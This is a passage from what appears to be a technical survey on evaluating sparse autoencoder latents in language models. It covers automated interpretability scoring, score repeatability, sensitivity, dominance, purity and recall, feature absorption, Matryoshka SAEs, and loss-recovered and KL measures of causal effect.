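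Descriptions based on top examples were more specific than those based on the whole range of firings, and better at ruling out passages where the latent did not fire. But they missed more of the weaker firings and were less accurate on average. Descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that used only the strongest firings would not have shown the difference between the two kinds of description.

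For the latent that fires on both A and B, sampling the whole range might produce the description "A or B". That is more accurate than "A" and would probably get a high score, but the latent still stands for two concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that automated scores measure whether someone can describe a latent's behaviour, not whether the description names a single concept. A latent that mixes five concepts can score well if the description lists all five.

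### Yes-or-no detection and predicted strength

The third step can use different kinds of prediction. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, a language model predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues proposed alternatives that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the model judges whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the unit fires.

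Scoring 100,000 latents with the same open model cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, but at least $3,600 by simulation. Paulo and colleagues also argue that predicting only whether a latent fires captures most of what there is to predict, because latents are usually inactive. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, with a mean strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 when it fires. Predicting 5 wherever it fires and 0 elsewhere accounts for about 86% of the variance in its values.

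The other 14% matters if strong and weak firings have different causes. For example, a latent might fire strongly on insults and weakly on any second-person pronoun. A description that reversed the two strengths would pick out the same passages as the correct description, so both would get the same detection score.

It is unclear from human ratings which approach is better. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

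### Very rare and nearly constant latents

A yes-or-no test needs passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't, and a random test set may not contain both. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and on only about 0.01% of tokens. If it fires in one passage in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that it fires in none of the passages in a random test set of 100. The description "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, as would any other description that led the scorer to answer "no" every time.

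A latent that fires in 99.9% of passages has the opposite problem. It would fire in every passage of about 90% of random 100-passage test sets, so those sets could not show that a description was too broad.

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing equal numbers of firing and silent passages, but the score then no longer measures how well a description would work on ordinary text. Suppose a description gives the right answer on 95% of each kind, for a latent that fires in one passage in 10,000. On ordinary text, it would wrongly pick out about 500 silent passages for every firing passage it found.

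Broad descriptions can score too well when a test randomly selects passages that don't activate the latent. Gao and colleagues made a similar objection to simulation, which Zhang and Wang illustrate with the description "stop" for a latent that actually fires on "don't stop" or "can't stop". Few random passages contain "stop" at all, so such a test would rarely expose the mistake. A better test would include passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the latent.

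### How repeatable the scores are

Even a well-designed score is of little use for choosing latents if it changes when someone repeats the measurement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment.

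They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. The correlation is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 |
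| Collection of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable overall, but none of the three scoring methods gave repeatable scores when the examples changed. Under detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when only the description's wording changed, which makes their good agreement with human ratings harder to rely on.

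A low intraclass correlation across different texts is not always a fault, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on novels. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text. The correlation can also be low because the latents differ little in quality. Each collection contained only 320,000 tokens, so larger samples might give steadier results.

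Averages over many latents were much more stable. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Even so, pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than SAE type did. A small difference between two papers' average scores is therefore weak evidence that one type of SAE is more readable.

### Does the latent fire on new text of the same kind?

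Top examples show where a latent fires but not where it fails to fire. A latent whose examples all contain harmful requests might fire on nearly every harmful request or on only a few. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it.

Tian and colleagues tested latents without using their written descriptions. They gave a language model 15 examples of a latent firing, ten of them top examples, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. If the new texts were written from the description instead, a failure to fire could reflect a problem with either the latent or the description.

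They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among readable latents in this sample, although the paper describes "many" such cases.

With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored low through bad luck. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under 0.2%, so luck is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

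Human judges who did not know which texts were generated rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples, which suggests that the failures were not due to poor imitation.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One likely cause is feature absorption. A larger dictionary has more latents for specific concepts, such as algebra, and these can stop a general latent for mathematics from activating. Among SAEs of the same width, those with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity.

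The figures cover only some latents. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and to still activate on at least 90% of its examples after the surrounding text was shortened. These rules excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The excluded latents are rarer or depend on longer contexts, and nobody knows whether their sensitivity is better or worse.

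### Are the most dominant latents less readable?

As with dense latents, a plain average can hide low scores among the latents that contribute most. Zhang and Wang, whose paper also describes "feature sharding", in which latents with nearly the same direction fire in different contexts, tested whether the largest contributors are as readable as the rest. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

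dominance of latent i on token t = zᵢₜ / Σⱼ zⱼₜ

Here zᵢₜ is the value of latent i on token t. If three latents fire with values 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average over all tokens, so it can gain dominance by firing often or strongly. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation. Dominance measures only the size of the SAE's values, not their effect on the model's computation, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to it.

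Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides an SAE's latents into quartiles by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes a description of each latent from its 20 top passages, without seeing the firing strengths. The same model then uses the description to rank three other passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. A latent's score is the share of 20 such rankings that the model gets exactly right. Three passages have six possible orders, so guessing would score about 17%.

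Every question includes both high and low activations, which avoids test sets in which the latent never fires or always fires. The rarest latents still go untested, because a latent must fire in at least 80 passages to qualify.

Ranking also tests whether a description correctly captures how strongly a latent activates. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial latents and paired each one's correct description with another that swapped the strong and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80. A method that predicts strength in coarse steps did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

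Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of SAEs. With so many SAEs, this is very unlikely to be chance, but the average gap is only 2.3 percentage points, or less than half a question out of 20. Both groups scored far above guessing.

The gap varied more by SAE type. The table includes P-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty starts as an L1 penalty and gradually becomes more like a count of active latents.

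| SAE type | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Gap in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 | Yes |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 | Yes |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 | Yes |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 | Yes |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 | No |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 | No |

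Zhang and Wang suggest that the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs show no significant gap because their L0, the number of latents active at once, was too high. The median L0 was 682 for JumpReLU SAEs and 1,383 for Gated SAEs, and the Gated figure exceeds the number of entries in a typical activation vector they reconstructed. When so many latents fire, none has a large share. Results on synthetic data, where sparsity was better controlled, support this explanation for JumpReLU but less so for Gated. Dominant latents matched a single known concept significantly less distinctly in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, but in only 3 of 15 Gated ones.

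The underlying language model also made a difference. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small, the dominant quarter scored 2.7 points higher than the rest.

### How well the dominance gap holds up

Dominant latents tend to fire more often, but that didn't fully explain the gap. When Zhang and Wang matched them with other latents of similar frequency in the same SAE, the gap was still 2.0 to 2.5 points. The limit on description length didn't explain the gap either. On 28 SAEs, it was 4.5 points when they asked for at most 15 words, 4.1 with 30 and 4.8 with 60.

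They also tried a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as writer, as judge and as both. In all three setups, the dominant quarter scored lower in at least five of the six SAEs, but the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly robust in these SAEs, but its size depends heavily on which models write and judge. These six SAEs also had unusually large gaps with the original model, averaging 11 points.

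The synthetic data allow a check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. In 71 of 105 SAEs, dominant latents had a significantly smaller difference than other latents between their correlations with the best-matching and second-best concepts. Their average correlation with the best-matching concept was still higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.27 for other latents. But they correlated even more strongly, at 0.62, with the presence of either of two concepts, as a latent that mixes two concepts would.

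The evidence from larger models is weaker. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If dominance made no difference, the dominant quarter would score lower in about half of the SAEs by chance, so the Qwen3 results are no evidence that dominant features generally score lower.

It is also unclear whether a lower ranking score means that a latent mixes concepts. When Zhang and Wang applied a yes-or-no test to the same latents in two SAEs, the gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points found by the ranking test disappeared. Two SAEs are too few to be sure, but the descriptions of dominant latents may have been about as good at predicting when a latent fires and worse only at predicting how strongly. Some of that weakness may come from the descriptions rather than the latents, because the descriptions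 were based on top passages.

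## Feature purity

If someone has labelled a text for a concept, researchers can compare a latent's firings with the labels without a written description of the latent. They can measure purity (which statisticians call precision), the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. A latent can have perfect purity and still miss half of a concept's occurrences, and SAE training can reward this even when the reconstruction has no error.

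### Purity and recall from one table

Suppose 500 of 10,000 tokens are legal language, and a latent fires on them like this:

| Strength of the latent | Legal tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 100 | 9,300 |
| Weak | 150 | 150 |
| Medium | 150 | 45 |
| Strong | 100 | 5 |

The latent fires 600 times, and 400 of those firings are on legal tokens:

purity = 400 / 600 = 67%

recall = 400 / 500 = 80%

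Purity and recall both depend on how strong an activation has to be to count as a firing. F1 combines them as 2 × purity × recall / (purity + recall).

| What counts as a firing | Purity | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Medium or strong | 83% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Strong only | 95% | 20% | 0.33 |

A person who looked only at top examples would think this latent was about 95% pure.

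Purity also depends on how broadly the concept is defined, even when the latent fires on the same tokens. Suppose "official language" covers 2,000 tokens, including all the legal ones and 160 of the 200 other tokens on which the latent fires. For this broader concept, purity rises to 93% and recall falls to 28%. If the narrower concept "contract clauses" covers only 100 tokens and the latent fires on 90 of them, purity is 15% and recall is 90%.

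A latent that fired at random would have a purity equal to the concept's share of the text, which is 5% for legal language and 20% for official language. Purity therefore means little unless we also know how common the concept is. The 67% purity for legal language would rise to 97% in a test set with equal numbers of legal and other tokens, because the latent being tested fires on only about 2% of the other tokens.

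### What purity does not measure

Purity is easy to confuse with three other properties. A latent is monosemantic if it stands for one concept, atomic if that concept doesn't break down into simpler ones, and readable if a person can tell what the concept is.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) describes a latent in a chess-playing model that fires when a move answers a diagonal check by creating a pin. A pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. The latent fires wherever this happens on the board and whichever piece is pinned. If nobody had thought of pins, the latent would still be monosemantic and pure for the property it tracks. But it would have low purity for every concept on a researcher's list, such as "knight on f3", and its top examples would look unrelated. Low purity for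 every listed concept is therefore weak evidence that a latent mixes concepts.

A latent for "red triangle" can be pure and readable without being atomic, if the model represents "red" and "triangle" separately. Zhang and Wang point out that judging whether a latent stands for one concept requires stating a level of detail. At any such level, a dictionary with too few latents must omit or combine concepts, and one with too many must leave latents unused or duplicate concepts.

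*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a latent as interpretable only if it behaves as a reasonable inspection suggests. By this definition, a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S" but doesn't activate on some words that start with S isn't interpretable, even if its purity is 100%.

### How training rewards incomplete latents

Suppose concept A occurs on 40% of tokens and concept B on half of those, never without A. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and both concepts always have strength 1. Two different pairs of latents reconstruct every token exactly:

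| Latents | Share of tokens on which each fires | L0 | L1 penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" and "B" | 40% and 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "A without B" and "A with B" | 20% and 20% | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0 |

The "A with B" latent points halfway between the two directions and fires with a value of 1.41, which reconstructs both concepts at once. This pair scores better on both sparsity measures, although its latent for A, which has a purity of 100%, misses half of A's occurrences (a recall of 50%).

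The "A with B" latent has perfect purity and recall for B because B never occurs without A, but half of what it adds to the reconstruction is A. Purity and recall depend only on when a latent fires, so they don't show whether its decoder direction mixes features.

Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption. They prove that, for two perpendicular features like these, moving gradually from the first pair of latents to the second steadily lowers the L1 penalty while keeping the error at zero. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, so it overstates the reduction, giving a penalty of 0.4 in this example instead of 0.48. The penalty still falls steadily if the lengths are fixed at 1.

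Absorption can arise wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", even if the implication is imperfect. In one toy experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone. In another, where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength was 0.75. A recall measurement that counted even weak firings would miss much of this partial absorption.

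### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption because the correct label is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the activation vector. They then found the latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe, and compared how well the two detected the letter.

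No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high purity and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the L0 of 200 or more that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for layer 12. The results don't necessarily conflict, because F1 depends on when latents fire, whereas the later estimate was based partly on decoder directions. Chanin and colleagues also warn against inferring an ideal L0 from these averages, since the results varied by letter.

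One SAE on layer 3 had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The second latent's similarity to the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then removed latents one at a time and measured how much the model still favoured the correct letter. For "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they took the S direction out of that latent, removing what remained had no significant effect. So the model was using the S direction for this word, but someone watching the "starts with S" latent would have concluded that it wasn't.

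They also measured an absorption rate, which is the share of words the probe classifies correctly that show absorption. A word counts if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest and points slightly towards the probe. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly.

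"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Its measure relies on removing latents and doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) avoids this limit by checking how much of the probe's direction a latent supplies, without removing the latent.

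These results cover only spelling, and nobody knows how often absorption affects concepts such as deception or bias, where a missed case could matter more. Reconstruction scores won't reveal absorption. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) note in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly.

### Splitting and sharding

Absorption is one of several ways in which a concept can end up spread over more than one latent:

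| Name | When the latents fire | What their directions contain |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several specific latents divide up a general concept | The general concept plus a specific detail |
| Absorption | A general latent remains but is silent on some cases, where specific latents fire instead | The specific latents also contain the general concept |
| Sharding | Latents for the same concept fire in different contexts | Nearly the same direction |

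Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of splitting in a first-layer SAE, which had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and the distinction may be useful. They detect splitting by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split.

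Absorption makes it hard to guess which cases a latent misses. The "starts with S" latent looks complete, and its top examples don't show that it fails to fire on "short".

Zhang and Wang's example of sharding comes from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In the sample, the "the" latent fired 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

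To test whether the two latents do the same thing, Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the activation vector in 18 prompts where neither latent was firing. The additions raised the model's score for the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. Their overall effects on the model's output were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

This is good evidence that the two latents have related effects, but it doesn't clearly separate sharding from splitting. A similarity of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, which is far from identical. If each latent combined a shared "determiner" direction of length 1 with its own detail of length 0.6, perpendicular to the shared direction and to the other latent's detail, their similarity would also be about 0.74, and this would be ordinary splitting. Zhang and Wang's hypothetical colour example is clearer. One latent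 might fire for colour only near gendered language, and another only in a certain grammatical position. Each would be pure for colour, but the context that determines which one fires would be unrelated to colour.

In a wider sample of latent pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents fired at mostly different positions in 21.5% of pairs. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption.

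### Measuring purity against labelled concepts

Board games provide exact labels because the rules determine where every piece is. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, one for chess and one for Othello, that had seen only lists of moves. For every combination of piece and square, they found the highest F1 score of any latent, then averaged these scores to get "coverage". They also tried to reconstruct the whole board using only latents that were at least 95% pure for some property. If any such latent fired, they marked its property as present.

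| Measure | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Here "reconstruction" means recovering the board, not the activation vector. The best single latent for a property usually identifies it poorly, but many pure latents together recover most of the board. A latent with perfect purity and an F1 of 0.48 would have a recall of only 32%. The SAEs seem to have learned many latents that each detect a property only in some positions, such as common arrangements of pieces, so a person would need to interpret many of them to track one knight.

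SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on coverage of the board than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, L0 and how well the model performed using the reconstructions. But researchers chose the list of properties used to measure coverage, so a latent for a strategic idea that isn't on the list doesn't raise the score.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* tests whether latents distinguish between meanings of the same word. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". For each pair, the test checks whether the same latent fires most strongly on the word in both sentences. Precision is the share of pairs with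 the same strongest latent in which the word has the same meaning. Specificity is the share of pairs with different meanings in which the strongest latents differ.

ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and L0. However, this F1 has a high baseline, because an SAE whose strongest latent depended only on the word, not its meaning, would score 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. Its specificity would be zero. Specificity generally rose in later layers of GPT-2 small, even as reconstruction got worse.

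The test also considers only the strongest latent, so a perfectly pure latent for the word "space" itself could count as a failure even if weaker latents distinguished the word's meanings.

For images, researchers often measure purity on top examples alone. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Purity@k, which takes the k image patches that most strongly activate a latent and measures the share with the same label. It also measures how many labelled classes have a good latent. *SPARC* (2025) takes the most common label among a latent's top images and measures its share. Choosing the label after seeing the images makes a high score easier to reach. *SPARC* also cautions that its labels are incomplete, so a purity score doesn't establish or rule out that a latent matches a concept.

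*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures feature purity without labels. Its score is the average similarity between all pairs of images, as computed by a separate image model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. When people chose the more coherent of two sets of top-activating images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

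On the image model CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent in a BatchTopK SAE of the same width as the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. Wider SAEs reached 1.00, but all these figures are for the best unit only, and a wider SAE has more chances to contain one very good latent. The score would also be low for a latent that represents an abstract concept whose examples look different from one another, such as "gifts".

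### What Matryoshka SAEs improve

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups, so the first group's error increases if a general latent in that group fails to activate on a case that a specific latent in a later group covers.

In the earlier example with concepts A and B, suppose the first group has one latent and the full SAE has two. Ignoring the decoder's offset, the errors are:

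| Latent in the first group | Error of the first group | Error of the full SAE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A plus a third of B | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Under Matryoshka training, the loss is lower for the complete latent for A than for the absorbed one. It is lower still for a latent that mixes in some of B, because the first group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE and so is subject to hedging. The training may therefore partly replace missing firings with mixed directions.

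Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

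Losing two points of explained variance is a small drawback compared with such a large fall in absorption. Training also took about 50% longer. At a higher L0, the language model worked about as well with the Matryoshka reconstructions as with the others, even though the Matryoshka reconstructions were less accurate. Automated interpretability scores were similar for the two types, so they evidently did not reflect the difference in absorption.

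Bussmann and colleagues also tracked a latent for female words across SAEs of different sizes, using a model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, it fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, it stopped firing on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on "Lily".

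In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures in the usual range of L0, though they did slightly worse on the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Absorption increased with width in the other types of SAE but generally not in Matryoshka SAEs. The Matryoshka advantage was clearest at 65,000 latents and could shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

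A newer design builds the hierarchy into the SAE by letting a specific latent fire only when its assigned general latent does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that firing together isn't enough to establish a general-to-specific relationship between two latents. One latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat", though those words have nothing to do with time. The method therefore also requires the general latent's direction to resemble the specific concept's.

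### Do latents need to be atomic?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope with two experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

The first experiment, called stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask and colleagues found both kinds of latent when they compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones also used many latents for finer versions of features the smaller ones already had.

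In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE to see whether those directions are sums of simpler ones. They used 2,304 meta-latents for an SAE with 49,152 latents, and about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. Absorption would produce the last part if the Einstein latent had taken over the first-letter direction.

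A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts identified the correct latent among five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

This is strong evidence that many latents share simpler components, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each direction may be specific to its latent. Like any other SAE, a meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse sums, so the parts it finds are not necessarily the model's own units. For example, one latent for the Android operating system had a part for Californian cities, which is hard to see as a component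 of that concept.

Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful even if their latents aren't atomic, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. An Einstein latent with high purity and recall works well for finding passages about Einstein, even if it can be divided further. But someone who wants to find everywhere a model uses the concept "scientist" can't rely on a single "scientist" latent if the Einstein latent has absorbed part of the "scientist" direction.

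## Causal effects on the model

Reconstruction error, top examples and purity describe activity inside the model, but not how that activity affects the output. To measure the effect, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes. Replacing whole activation vectors with their reconstructions tests whether the SAE has kept the information the model uses. Changing a single latent tests whether its effect on the output matches its description. An SAE can do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

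### Loss recovered

To test the whole reconstruction, researchers run the language model up to the SAE's layer, put the reconstruction in place of the activation vector, and let the remaining layers finish. They then measure the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen and colleagues use a standard score called loss recovered, which is equivalent to:

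loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the reconstructions replace that layer's activations, and H₀ is the loss when those activations are all set to zero. The score is 1 if the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged and 0 if they raise it as much as zeroing the activations does.

Suppose H is 2, H₀ is 12 and H* is 2.5. Loss recovered is then 9.5/10, or 95%. But the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% at a loss of 2 to 8.2% at a loss of 2.5. The score is high mainly because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss to 12, which makes the denominator large.

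Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest SAE. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The researchers consider this comparison with training compute a more natural measure than loss recovered.

Loss also ignores how the model divides probability among the tokens that didn't come next. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same, although the model now prefers a different alternative. The KL divergence detects the change:

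KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL divergence is about 0.42 in this example, and it would be zero only if the two sets of probabilities were identical.

### Why squared error and loss can disagree

Squared error depends only on the length of the reconstruction error, but the error's effect on the model also depends on its direction. If δ is a small error and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector, the loss changes by about g · δ. For example, if g = (0, 2), the errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a squared error of 0.01, but the first leaves the loss about the same and the second changes it by about 0.2.

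The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses this argument to explain why an SAE on the small model Pythia-410M raised the loss by about 76% despite an explained variance of 0.96. That SAE used only eight latents per token and was trained on just 10 million tokens. With 32 latents per token, ten times more training data cut the increase in loss from 29% to 8%, so too little training probably caused part of the 76% increase.

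Squared error is a better guide to an SAE's effect on the model's predictions when the SAEs being compared are similar. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and KL divergence when they varied only the dictionary size. The relationship differed between types of SAE, with TopK SAEs damaging the model's predictions less than the other types at the same squared error.

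### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors on GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result suggested that SAEs systematically lost something important.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, also found that SAE errors disturbed the model's predictions more than Gurnee's random errors did, but they questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. These errors generally disturbed the predictions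 about as much as the SAE's did, though the match varied by layer.

SAE errors are therefore probably not pathological, but Gurnee's results still matter when interpreting MSE. These errors lie largely in directions the model is sensitive to, so they do more harm than the same amount of evenly spread noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the reconstruction errors of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation vector to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs largely miss some subspaces. Large SAEs also tended to have their greatest errors on the same tokens as small ones.

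In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. It also seems to contain fewer features that the dictionary has yet to learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part also harms the model's predictions, and wider dictionaries may not be enough to remove it.

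### Training on the model's output

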